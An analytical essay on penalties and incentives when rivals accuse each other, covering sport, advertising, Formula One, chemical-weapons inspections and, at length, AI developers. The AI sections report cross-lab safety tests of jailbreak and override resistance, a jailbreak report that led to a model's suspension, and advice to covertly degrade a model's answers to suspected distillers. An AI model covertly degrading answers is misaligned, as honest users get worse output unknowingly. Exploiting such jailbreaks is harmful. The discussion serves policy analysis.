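A fine could distinguish between these accusers if it applied only to deliberate falsehoods. Buccirossi and colleagues consider a second trial, held if the first fails, to decide whether the accuser fabricated the charge. Suppose the fine is 30 and the second trial is wrong 20% of the time. After a rejected accusation, an honest accuser expects to pay 6 and a dishonest one 24. The only competitors who report are then the two with a warning sign.

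This solution works only if the second trial can distinguish dishonest accusers from mistaken ones. An employee who forges documents leaves evidence of the lie, but a competitor that accuses a rival on a guess can claim that its suspicion was sincere, and its internal messages may be the only evidence to the contrary. The controller could ask accusers to state at the outset what they observed and how sure they are, so that those statements can be checked in the second trial.

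### Who pays the penalty

Other people often benefit when someone breaks a rule. In *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, Wu and Bayer (2025) mention the Essendon Football Club in Australia, where coaching staff and sports scientists ran a supplements programme that included substances later deemed illegal. If only the athlete is liable, the manager has a strong incentive to encourage cheating. Sharing the penalty gives the manager a reason to stop, but it also reduces the penalty the athlete faces.

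In the model, two teams, each with a contestant and a manager, compete for shares of a prize. Both members say whether they want to cheat, and chance decides whose choice counts. The contestants then see whether each team is cheating and choose how hard to work. In the experiment, the prize was 90, cheating doubled the value of effort, and contestants received two-thirds of their team's share. An audit caught cheats 25% of the time.

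With these numbers, cheating raises the team's share by 15, and the manager receives 5 of this. A manager who pays a third of the fine expects to lose about 4.6 if the fine is 55, which is less than the gain from cheating, and about 5.4 if it is 65, which is more. The manager breaks even at a fine of 60.

After allowing for effort, a contestant gains about 11.7 from cheating against a clean team and 8.3 against a cheating one. A contestant who pays the whole fine expects to lose at least 13.75, and so never wants to cheat. One who pays two-thirds expects to lose 9.2 or 10.8, depending on the fine, and will cheat if the other team is likely enough to be clean. In equilibrium, half of these contestants want to cheat at either fine. Sharing the lower fine should therefore increase cheating, because it makes some contestants willing to cheat without deterring managers.

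Wu and Bayer tested this with 248 participants, who played 20 rounds against the same opponents.

| Fine | Who pays | Cheating predicted | Cheating observed | Contestants | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | contestant only | 50% | 61% | 42% | 80% |
| 65 | both | 25% | 53% | 50% | 56% |
| 55 | contestant only | 50% | 62% | 45% | 80% |
| 55 | both | 75% | 62% | 62% | 62% |

Sharing the higher fine reduced cheating, but by much less than predicted. In the last ten rounds the reduction was about 11 percentage points, which is only marginally significant. Sharing the lower fine made no difference overall, because contestants cheated more but managers cheated less, even though cheating was still profitable for managers.

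Wu and Bayer then added sessions with a fine of 40, where sharing liability should have raised cheating from 50% to 100%. It rose only from 58% to 63%, and most of the gap disappeared in later rounds. They conclude that controllers need not worry much that sharing liability will increase cheating. However, the pairs in the experiment were anonymous and could not discuss their decisions, whereas a real manager may be able to dismiss an athlete who refuses to cheat.

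The experiment relied on random audits, so it does not show how joint liability affects reporting. A manager who shares the penalty has more reason both to prevent violations and to hide those that have already happened. Employees who share the penalty may need immunity before they will report a violation. A penalty on the whole firm probably raises B for an outside rival, because the rival gains more from the firm's exclusion than from the dismissal of one engineer.

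## Comparing existing systems in which competitors report each other

Some rivals already accuse each other under fixed rules that set a price for doing so. American companies challenge each other's advertising before the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body. Formula One teams protest against each other's cars and driving. States that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand inspections on each other's territory. The table compares these three systems, using BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025), the FIA's *International Sporting Code* (2026) and the text of the convention.

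| | Advertising challenge | Formula One protest | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may accuse | anyone willing to be named | a competing team | any member state |
| Price of accusing | fee of $8,000 to $48,000 for a standard case | deposit of €20,000 | none |
| The accused meanwhile | can keep running the advertisement | cannot collect the prize | must let inspectors in within days |
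| If the accusation fails | accuser has lost the fee, as it would have by winning | accuser loses the deposit and pays for any dismantling of the car | accuser may have to pay for the inspection if the request was abusive |
| Use | 106 competitor cases closed in 2025 | at least two protests in 2025 | no request by 2021 |
| Accusations upheld | 60 of 65 decisions, at least in part | neither of those two | none to uphold |

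### Advertising challenges

An advertiser challenged before the National Advertising Division has to produce evidence for its claims. The accuser therefore needs only a suspicion that the rival cannot support them, not proof of a violation. A standard case can take 70 business days. The Division cannot impose fines, so it recommends that the advertiser change or drop the claim. If a company refuses to take part or comply, BBB National Programs, which runs the Division, refers it to the Federal Trade Commission.

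The fee depends on the accuser's revenue. Without the partner discount, a company with revenue below $250 million pays $10,000 for a standard case, and one with $5 billion or more pays $48,000. Even a successful accuser does not get the fee back, so it is part of c in the accusation formula, not F. If D and F are zero, a challenge is profitable when the chance of success is above c/B. For a company that would gain $200,000 from stopping the advertisement, that threshold is 5% at the lower fee and 24% at the higher one. Large companies usually have more at stake, so the real gap between these thresholds is probably smaller.

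The rules also limit D, the gain from the accusation itself. The Division can drop a case if either side publicises it, and neither side may issue a press release about the decision or use it in advertising. The accused learns who the accuser is, but has to file a separate challenge to make a counter-accusation.

According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026), competitors brought 106 of the 143 cases closed that year. The Division opened 34 itself, and consumers brought none. Of the competitors' cases, 65 ended in a decision about the advertising:

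- in 41, the advertiser had to modify or discontinue its claims, or had already done so
- in 19, some claims stood and others did not
- in 5, all the claims stood

Accusers thus succeeded at least partly in 92% of decisions and fully in 63%. The rest of the 106 were mostly checks on compliance with earlier decisions and cases closed without a ruling. An appeal board heard eight cases and overturned none, which suggests the Division makes few errors, although the same organisation runs both bodies.

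Leaders did much of the accusing in 2025, although the tournament models predict that contestants mostly attack the leader. Procter & Gamble brought at least seven challenges that led to a decision, mainly against smaller brands of soap, nappies and cleaning products, and succeeded at least partly in all of them. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk brought nine cases against clinics, pharmacies and other sellers of compounded versions of their weight-loss drugs. Eight ended with changes to the advertising and one with a referral to the government. The maker of the original drug has less reason to leave the accusing to someone else than a contestant among equals does, because it will probably gain many of the customers a small seller loses.

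One accuser's record does fit the prediction about leaders. GuruNanda, which sells oral-care products, won both of its challenges against a smaller rival, Oral Essentials, but three of its four against Procter & Gamble failed completely. Only five challenges failed completely that year, including these three. A company with more to gain from hurting the leader will accuse it on weaker evidence, so more of those accusations should fail. But Procter & Gamble can also afford better studies of its products, which could explain the failures, and four cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

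The threat of a counter-accusation did not stop these companies from accusing their rivals. Oral Essentials also won a challenge against GuruNanda, and ZenBusiness and Tailor Brands, two firms that help people set up companies, each had some success against the other. Losing a few advertising claims is a mild penalty, so these companies have less to fear from retaliation than athletes whose careers it could end. Reckitt Benckiser and JB7 challenged each other's probiotics, and the Division closed both cases without a decision, one in May and the other in June. This would be consistent with a truce, but cases also close for other reasons. If two companies agree to drop a case, the Division can still pursue the same claims itself, which gives a company less reason to make a deal with its accuser.

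### Protests between Formula One teams

A Formula One team that objects to a rival's car or driving usually has 30 minutes after the provisional results are published to lodge a protest with the stewards, the officials who judge rule breaches at a race. The team must pay a deposit, which was €2,000 until 2026. The stewards return it only if the protest succeeds, unless fairness requires otherwise.

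Red Bull lodged two unsuccessful protests over George Russell's win for Mercedes at the 2025 Canadian Grand Prix, according to Harden's *FIA takes action for F1 2026 as Martin Brundle detects Verstappen change*. GPFans reports that Red Bull accused Russell of braking erratically behind the safety car and of "unsportsmanlike intent" in complaining over the radio about its driver Max Verstappen. GPblog's *FIA slams F1 teams with huge 900% protest fee hike* quotes Russell, who was not neutral, as saying that the €2,000 fee meant nothing to a team with nine-figure profits and that a six-figure sum might make teams think twice.

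The formula supports him. Suppose a successful protest is worth €500,000 to the accuser, and leave out D and c.

| Deposit | Team protests if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| €2,000 | 0.4% |
| €20,000 | 3.8% |
| €200,000 | 29% |

The FIA, motor sport's governing body, set the deposit for a protest at €20,000, which still leaves room for very speculative protests. A lost deposit also counts towards the team's annual spending limit, so losing it is somewhat worse for the team than losing €20,000 alone. The accuser can gain a lot because, unlike in the doping model, the runner-up receives the winner's prize. If the stewards disqualify the winner of a full-length race, the driver in second place moves from 18 points to 25, while the winner loses all 25.

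The rules work better when a protest requires officials to take a car apart. The stewards can demand a further deposit for the estimated cost, and the losing side pays the bill, so a mistaken accusation costs more when it causes more work. The stewards can also penalise an accuser that acted in bad faith. But teams may not protest jointly, so one team has to take the whole risk even if several would gain places from a successful protest.

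Deposits do not affect allegations that teams make outside the formal process. Red Bull reportedly upset McLaren in 2025 by suggesting that McLaren had cheated, including by putting water in its tyres. PlanetF1's *F1 investigating critical rule change to stamp out ‘dishonest allegations’* describes the concern that teams use such claims to distract their rivals, which is a clear case of D. McLaren's chief executive, Zak Brown, wanted accusers to attach their names to their claims and put up some money.

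The February 2026 version of the Formula One regulations (FIA, 2026) includes a route of this kind for allegations that need a longer investigation. A team must submit evidence, have its chief executive or team principal sign the report, and keep the report confidential. It must also pay a non-refundable fee of €10,000 and a deposit of €40,000. With the same €500,000 at stake, and assuming that the FIA investigates, reporting is profitable on average if the chance of success is above about 9%.

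The FIA keeps the deposit only if it investigates and finds nothing to charge, and returns it if it declines to investigate. An accuser with a plausible but mistaken suspicion can therefore lose €50,000, while one whose report is too weak to investigate loses €10,000. If the aim is to discourage baseless reports, the weaker report should lose more, but returning the deposit does protect teams from losing a large sum because the FIA was unwilling to act.

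Evidence on how often Formula One accusations succeed comes from scattered cases. In a related procedure, teams can ask the stewards to review a decision in light of new evidence. Haas, Aston Martin, McLaren and Mercedes all did so in 2023, and only Aston Martin succeeded, according to Professional Motorsport World. The formula predicts a low success rate when asking is nearly free, but six cases from two procedures cannot show that the rate is low.

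### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects a violation can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the treaty, must send a team as soon as possible. The accused state must give the inspectors access within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but it may shield sensitive equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons.

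The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping a request requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The inspection therefore goes ahead if at least eleven members abstain or vote against stopping it. Afterward, the Council can consider whether the request was an abuse and whether the accuser should pay some of the cost.

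By 2021, 24 years after the convention came into force, no state had requested a challenge inspection. This is despite rules that, of the three systems, put the least burden on the accuser and are the hardest for the accused to block.

IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* (2013), an article from an Indian defence institute, notes that some members had broken the treaty, so general compliance does not fully explain the lack of inspection requests. States also suspected violations. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it, which Iran denied, but never asked for an inspection. A public accusation brings whatever D there is without giving an inspector the chance to disprove it.

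A state that formally requests an inspection takes risks that the treaty does not list. It may have to reveal how it obtained its information, and the accused can demand an inspection in return. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused used the 108 hours to clean up, the result would also publicly vindicate the accused. A state that is certain of a violation may still doubt that an inspection would confirm it, like the doped loser whose rival is likely to pass the test. These are plausible explanations for the lack of formal requests, but the record is not enough to determine how much each one matters.

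States have used means other than challenge inspections even in serious cases. In April 2018 a coalition led by the United States bombed sites in Syria a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. In 2020 an OPCW investigation, conducted without a challenge inspection, found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the organisation's staff had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons.

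The right to an inspection may still deter some violations. In McAfee and colleagues' model of private antitrust suits, a sufficiently credible threat to sue stops every violation, so nobody has to sue. But no state has carried out the threat of an inspection in 24 years, so that threat is not very credible.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Competitors also appear to expose few of each other's frauds. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news items per case to find out who first brought it to light.

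Employees exposed 17% of the cases, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Dyck and colleagues don't report a separate share for competitors in their main results. The groups they list separately, which also include analysts, shareholders, law firms and short sellers (investors who bet on a share price falling), account for about 91%, leaving at most about 9% for competitors and everyone else combined.

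The most likely reason competitors do not report more accounting fraud is that they see too little of what happens inside rival firms. Dyck and colleagues estimate that access to inside information raises the probability of detecting a fraud by 15 percentage points, although the effect disappears when larger frauds are given more weight. A rival can watch an advertisement and test the product in its own laboratory, but false accounts look much like true ones from outside. Similarly, much of the conduct in Formula One takes place on camera, while the secret production of chemical weapons is hard to observe.

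The 9% figure could be too low if competitors secretly tip off the people credited with exposing frauds. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that employees may have done this. A company that wants a rival investigated but fears retaliation has good reason to tip off a journalist instead of reporting the rival itself.

Changing the rules can also change who exposes fraud. After a 2002 auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, the share of frauds they exposed rose from 6% to 24%. Competitors who exposed a small share in one period might therefore expose more under different rules.

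### What an upheld rate leaves out

Advertising accusers win at least partly in 92% of decisions. This rate covers only the accusations that companies filed, so it leaves out violations that rivals noticed but didn't report, or never noticed at all. It is therefore not enough to conclude that companies accuse each other honestly or that the system works well.

In the first worked example, 100 of 1,000 competitors were guilty, and rivals saw a warning sign for 80 of the guilty competitors and 45 of the innocent ones. Suppose the rival also has documents in 31 of these 125 cases, and 30 of those 31 competitors are guilty. The table shows what happens as the price of accusing rises, assuming the controller never errs.

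| Rivals accuse if they have | Accusations | Upheld | Violations nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| no evidence at all | 1,000 | 10% | 0 |
| the warning sign | 125 | 64% | 20 |
| documents | 31 | 97% | 70 |

A controller that raised its fee might increase its upheld rate from 64% to 97% but learn of only 30 violations instead of 80. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what an investigation costs and how much harm an undetected violation does, neither of which the upheld rate measures.

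Upheld rates are also hard to compare across systems because the rules on proof differ. An advertiser has to justify its claims, so doubt counts against the accused. In disciplinary cases under the Formula One regulations, the FIA must prove the breach to a standard above the balance of probability. The same accusers with the same evidence would therefore win more often under the advertising rules.

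The Division's own monitoring evidently catches some misleading advertisements that competitors did not challenge, or at least did not challenge first. In 2025 the Division ruled on the advertising in 24 cases that it had opened itself, and in each of them at least one claim did not stand. But the Division looks for doubtful claims, especially about health and new technology, so these cases cannot show how common misleading advertising is. To measure that, it would have to check a random sample of advertisements.

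## Judging reports between AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google and SpaceXAI. Each can test the products its rivals sell, as competing advertisers can, but knows little about how those rivals train their models or what they have yet to release.

### What developers can observe of each other

| Conduct | What a rival can observe | Evidence |
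|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of a released model | the model's answers to any test the rival runs | strong, and others can repeat it |
| Misuse of the rival's own service | accounts, payments, timing and requests in its logs | strong, but only the rival holds it |
| Training, security and internal safety tests | indirect signs, such as surprisingly fast progress | weak |
| Unreleased models | rumours and remarks by former employees | very weak |

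In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) reported that two Claude models matched or slightly outperformed its own best models at keeping to their original instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. They also declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, but it saw concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse.

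Unlike the vegetable packers in West Bengal, neither company marked its rival down across the board, but neither had much reason to. No penalty depended on the results, each company knew that the other was testing it too, and OpenAI had launched a newer model, GPT-5, before it published its results. The exercise is therefore weak evidence of how honest they would be if a bad result could stop a rival's release.

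Even these tests had flaws. In one jailbreaking test, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated grader. In another, OpenAI tested Claude with prompts that people had found by attacking OpenAI's own models, and Claude may have had different weaknesses. OpenAI warned readers against sweeping conclusions. A controller that receives a rival's test results should therefore have someone else rerun the tests, which is at least possible with a released model.

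It is much harder to know whether a developer ran the safety tests it promised, or how well it protects its models from theft. A rival may suspect a developer of skipping tests if its model came out sooner than proper testing would seem to allow. This inference is less reliable than the losing athlete's inference about the winner. Only doping could separate two equally matched athletes, but a developer may be ahead because it has more computing power or a better idea.

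### Accusations of distillation

The best-documented accusations between developers concern distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

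Anthropic used its own logs to match internet addresses and account data to the three companies and, in DeepSeek's case, to trace accounts to specific researchers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary customer would be unlikely to leave all these traces, so if the description is accurate, the likelihood ratio is high. But Anthropic published only its conclusions, so outsiders have to trust its account of the logs.

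Anthropic adds that industry partners had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms. Those partners may share its interest in stopping Chinese competitors, which would make their agreement less persuasive. But they have separate logs, so they are not simply repeating what Anthropic told them, and a controller could compare the two sets of records.

Anthropic had a lot to gain from the accusation. It supports American export controls on advanced chips, and argued that people wrongly take the fast progress of Chinese developers as proof that the controls do not work. If officials believed the accusation, they might tighten the controls, which would be part of B, the gain from a successful accusation. Publicity alone could strengthen the case for controls, which would be part of D, the gain from the accusation itself. Anthropic probably had little to lose, since it does not offer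 commercial access to Claude in China.

The seriousness of the conduct is also disputed. Developers routinely distil their own models, and the three companies' alleged offence was breaking Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) noted that the line between such conduct and standard industry practice is blurred. Anthropic's post includes no response from the three companies.

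In September 2026, three American security agencies repeated the accusation and extended it to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The agencies can draw on intelligence that no developer has, but they may also have relied on the developers' logs. If they did, a reader who treats the advisory as an independent accusation is counting some of the evidence twice. The section on DeepSeek lists 12 American models and nine skills that the company allegedly extracted, but it doesn't include the records behind the list. It also says that GPT-5 was among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came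 out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or made a mistake.

The evidence that some distillation took place is therefore much stronger than the evidence that these companies depend on it. The advisory describes DeepSeek's alleged campaign first and in most detail, but Anthropic attributed only about 1% of the exchanges it found to DeepSeek.

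The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise American developers who suspect distillation to subtly alter their models' responses so that they are less useful for training. This counts as sabotage in tournament theory, although it is a defence against someone who is breaking the rules. The developer can do it without a controller, so nobody outside the company checks whether the suspicion was right. If it was wrong, an honest customer gets worse answers without knowing it.

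### The report that took a model offline

In June 2026, a report about a competitor's model led the American government to stop that model's release within about a day. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, with safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, and he did the same day.

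A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on June 12 the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5 (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). An official said the two sides had already talked for hours that day. A letter imposing export controls followed in the early evening, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The models returned on July 1, in what Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) calls a fragile truce.

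The accusation was true, but the jailbreak was probably minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested, including models from OpenAI and Moonshot, could do the same. Even so, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests.

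These tests come from the accused, so outside opinions matter more. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls and re-examine its analysis. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that she saw prompts that supported defensive security work, not mass exploitation. Anthropic had given her the findings, but she was free to disagree with the company. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, also examined the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong, though this is also Anthropic's account.

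Amazon is unlikely to have intended sabotage, because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the company's troubles. Jassy also told the Treasury Secretary that he was concerned about other developers' models as well. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected the government to act as it did. But a hostile competitor could have made the same report, and would now know that such a report can lead the government to act.

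The order had other causes besides the report. Anthropic had been in a public dispute with the Pentagon, and had upset officials by giving more organisations access to Mythos than they had approved. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A report about a company that officials trusted might have led only to a phone call. The value of an accusation therefore depends partly on the accused's standing with the government, which is unrelated to whether it broke a rule.

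### What an accuser would gain and risk

Nobody has measured what a rival's delay is worth to a competitor, but it could easily be a very large sum. When the government acted, Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. If the suspension had moved a thousandth of that value to three rivals, split equally, each would have gained about $320 million, whether or not the accusation was sound. By comparison, the highest standard fee for an advertising challenge is $48,000, and a Formula One team risks €50,000 on a formal report, so sums of that size would not deter an AI developer.

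Developers also behave as if delay would do them serious harm. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an industry in which many people want everyone to slow down, but no company can do so alone without losing too much. In a contest, much of what a company loses by slowing down alone goes to its rivals, who would gain in the same way if a regulator slowed it down.

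B is harder to estimate. It could be larger than D if the controller kept a model off the market permanently, but it could be negative if officials responded to one company's violation with stricter rules for all. Anthropic argued in June that the standard the government had applied to Fable 5 would halt almost every new release in the industry.

The penalty for a rejected accusation, F, is close to zero. Lying to federal officials is a crime in the United States, but a company that exaggerates a real test result has not clearly lied. In June, most of the experts Herrera and Nolan quote criticised the government, not Amazon.

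Retaliation, however, could be expensive, because these rivals also do business with each other. Anthropic sells its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has agreed to use computing capacity from SpaceX. A supplier that wants revenge can offer worse terms when a contract comes up for renewal. This may be one reason the most prominent accusations in 2026 were against Chinese companies, which have fewer such ties to American developers.

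Reporting a rival is also riskier when the accuser has committed the same violation. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a company that reports a rival's jailbreak can expect a similar report about its own models. In June, Anthropic defended itself partly by claiming that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same things as Fable 5. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said nothing in public about the dispute in its first week. He may have been wary of drawing attention to his own models, or seen no need to speak when the government was already acting against his main rival.

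### Official channels

A competitor with evidence against another developer has several places to take it, but few of them suit a broken safety promise.

- Anthropic set up a programme on the platform HackerOne where security researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. A rival's researchers would seem to qualify, but the accused company reviews the submission itself.
- An executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for a federal clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, in which Anthropic has promised to take part. A clearinghouse of this kind handles flaws in software, not complaints about a company's conduct.
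- California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 directs a state office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. This does not exclude competitors, but the law defines these incidents narrowly, for example as a loss of control over a model that causes injury.
- The European Union's AI Act lets companies that build products on another company's model complain to the EU's AI Office about that model's provider. A competitor can use this route only if it is also such a customer.

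Jassy telephoned a senior official instead of using any of these. The call was faster, required no written evidence and carried no penalty for overstating the case. As long as the largest companies can make such calls, a formal channel with fees and fines will mostly attract companies without that access.

### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law treats a report to the government very differently from an agreement between rivals. Under the *Omni* decision, a company that asks the government to act against a competitor is protected from antitrust liability unless it is using the process itself to do harm. So a developer with real evidence can go to an agency at little antitrust risk, even if it hopes to profit from the report.

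Talks between developers are riskier. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued them in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers argue the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

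The companies disagree about how much of an obstacle antitrust law is to safety conversations between them. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The subscribers' complaint is not a ruling and does not settle who is right, but it shows that even public statements of agreement can lead to a lawsuit. A cautious lawyer would advise against discussing a rival's violations with the rival.

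Developers can probably exchange information about outside attacks more safely. The three security agencies urge developers to compare suspicious activity across their services, and Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other developers. But the agencies' recommendation does not exempt developers from antitrust law, and a joint decision to cut off a customer would be harder to defend than an exchange of data.

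Having each developer report separately to an agency avoids most of this risk. It also gives rivals less opportunity to agree not to report each other, which could be easier if they met regularly in private to discuss each other's safety problems.

### A worked example

Suppose that one developer in ten breaks a safety rule, and that rivals may see the same warning sign as in the basic calculation. The sign might be a release too soon after training for the developer to have run the promised tests. A rival that sees the sign puts the probability of a violation at 64%, and one that doesn't puts it at 2.3%.

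Let B be 20, D 12, F 5 and c 2. These values are invented, but they reflect a contest in which delay is valuable and false reports cost little. The accusation threshold is

q* = (5 + 2 − 12) / (20 + 5) = −0.2

Since the threshold is negative, every rival accuses, whether or not it has seen the sign. Most of D comes from the interruption to the accused's work. If the controller checks the report confidentially while the work continues, D might fall to 1. The threshold would then be 0.24, and only rivals that had seen the sign would accuse.

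Suppose the accuser has broken the same rule and expects an investigation to expose it, which adds 15 to c. With the confidential check, the threshold rises to 0.84, and even an accuser that has seen the sign stays silent. The table includes a fourth case, in which the accuser has broken the rule and the check still stops the rival's work.

| How the controller checks | Has the accuser broken the rule too? | D | c | q* | The rival accuses | Controller's belief after an accusation |
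|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| work stops | no | 12 | 2 | −0.20 | always | 10% |
| confidentially, work continues | no | 1 | 2 | 0.24 | only on the sign | 64% |
| confidentially, work continues | yes | 1 | 17 | 0.84 | never | no accusation arrives |
| work stops | yes | 12 | 17 | 0.40 | only on the sign | 64% |

In the fourth case, the accuser's fear of exposure offsets the temptation to delay a rival, so its reports are informative. A controller therefore has to introduce confidential checks and immunity together. If it introduced only confidential checks, it would lose good reports from accusers that had broken the rule themselves. Immunity alone would return c to 2, and everyone would accuse.

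Partial immunity can be enough, which matters because an agency cannot promise that customers or another government will not sue over what the report reveals. With the confidential check, a rival that has seen the sign reports as long as c is below 12, so the controller needs to remove only a little more than 5 of the additional 15.

A rival is also less certain to stay silent if the violation is common. When more than about a quarter of developers break the rule, a rival that sees the sign is over 84% sure of a violation and reports it even without immunity. A developer that has broken the rule may have good reason to think others have too. But this calculation leaves out future contests, in which the accused can report the accuser in return.

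A large fine could replace the confidential check. If the controller's investigation stops the rival's work, so that D stays at 12, a fine F between about 11 and 63 would make clean rivals accuse only when they see the sign. The fine would have to be nearly as large as the gain from the delay, which could be hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier developer. A smaller company could not risk a fine that large, even if its suspicion were sound.

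### Conditions for informative reports

With B at 20 and F at 5, rivals accuse only on the sign if

0.6 < F + c − D < 16

The middle expression is the accuser's net loss when an accusation fails. Rivals accuse without evidence if this loss is below the lower limit, and stay silent even when they have evidence if it is above the upper limit. B, the amount one developer would gain from another's downfall, matters much less. With the confidential check and a clean accuser, any B between about 4.4 and 257 gives the same result, so a controller does not need a good estimate of it.

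Several practical requirements follow, with limits that apply to a clean accuser in this example.

- The check should interrupt the accused as little as possible. D has to stay below about 6.4, roughly half of what it was when the work stopped.
- Rivals need some real evidence. They still report if the sign appears in only 20% of guilty cases instead of 80%, but not if it appears in fewer than about 14%.
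- The controller has to be right at least 77% of the time. If it errs more often than that, even the confidential check does not prevent accusations without evidence.
- An accuser that broke the same rule needs immunity for its own past violation.
- The controller should also check developers that nobody has accused. Otherwise it cannot interpret their rivals' silence, and any investigation suggests to the accused that a rival reported it.

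One proposal from September 2026 could meet the first and last of these requirements. Amodei suggested that developers give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). If these evaluators also received reports from competitors, they could investigate the claims without stopping anyone's work. Their questions would not reveal that someone had complained, because they would be there all the time. The arrangement would work less well if the evaluators depended on the company they were examining for future access, since they might then prefer not to find problems, like the sports organisers who prefer not to find doping.

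### Where the comparison with sport fails

In the doping model, everyone knows what the rule forbids, but AI developers' promises are often much less precise. Amodei hopes for limits on the rate of AI progress and for a "speed limit" on models that develop improved versions of themselves, but a controller could not enforce either without a way to measure progress. A promise to give evaluators access is easier to check, because the controller can find out whether an evaluator has a badge. If a rule is so vague that the controller would misjudge one case in four, the error rate is above the 23% at which rivals in the example start to accuse without evidence.

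There is also no reliable equivalent of a drug test. The dispute over Fable 5 was about how serious a jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. Amazon's discovery would probably have scored low on the first measure, since other models could do the same work. Such a scale would make the controller more accurate. But the companies drafting it could also accuse others or be accused themselves, so each has reason to prefer a scale that treats its own weaknesses as minor.

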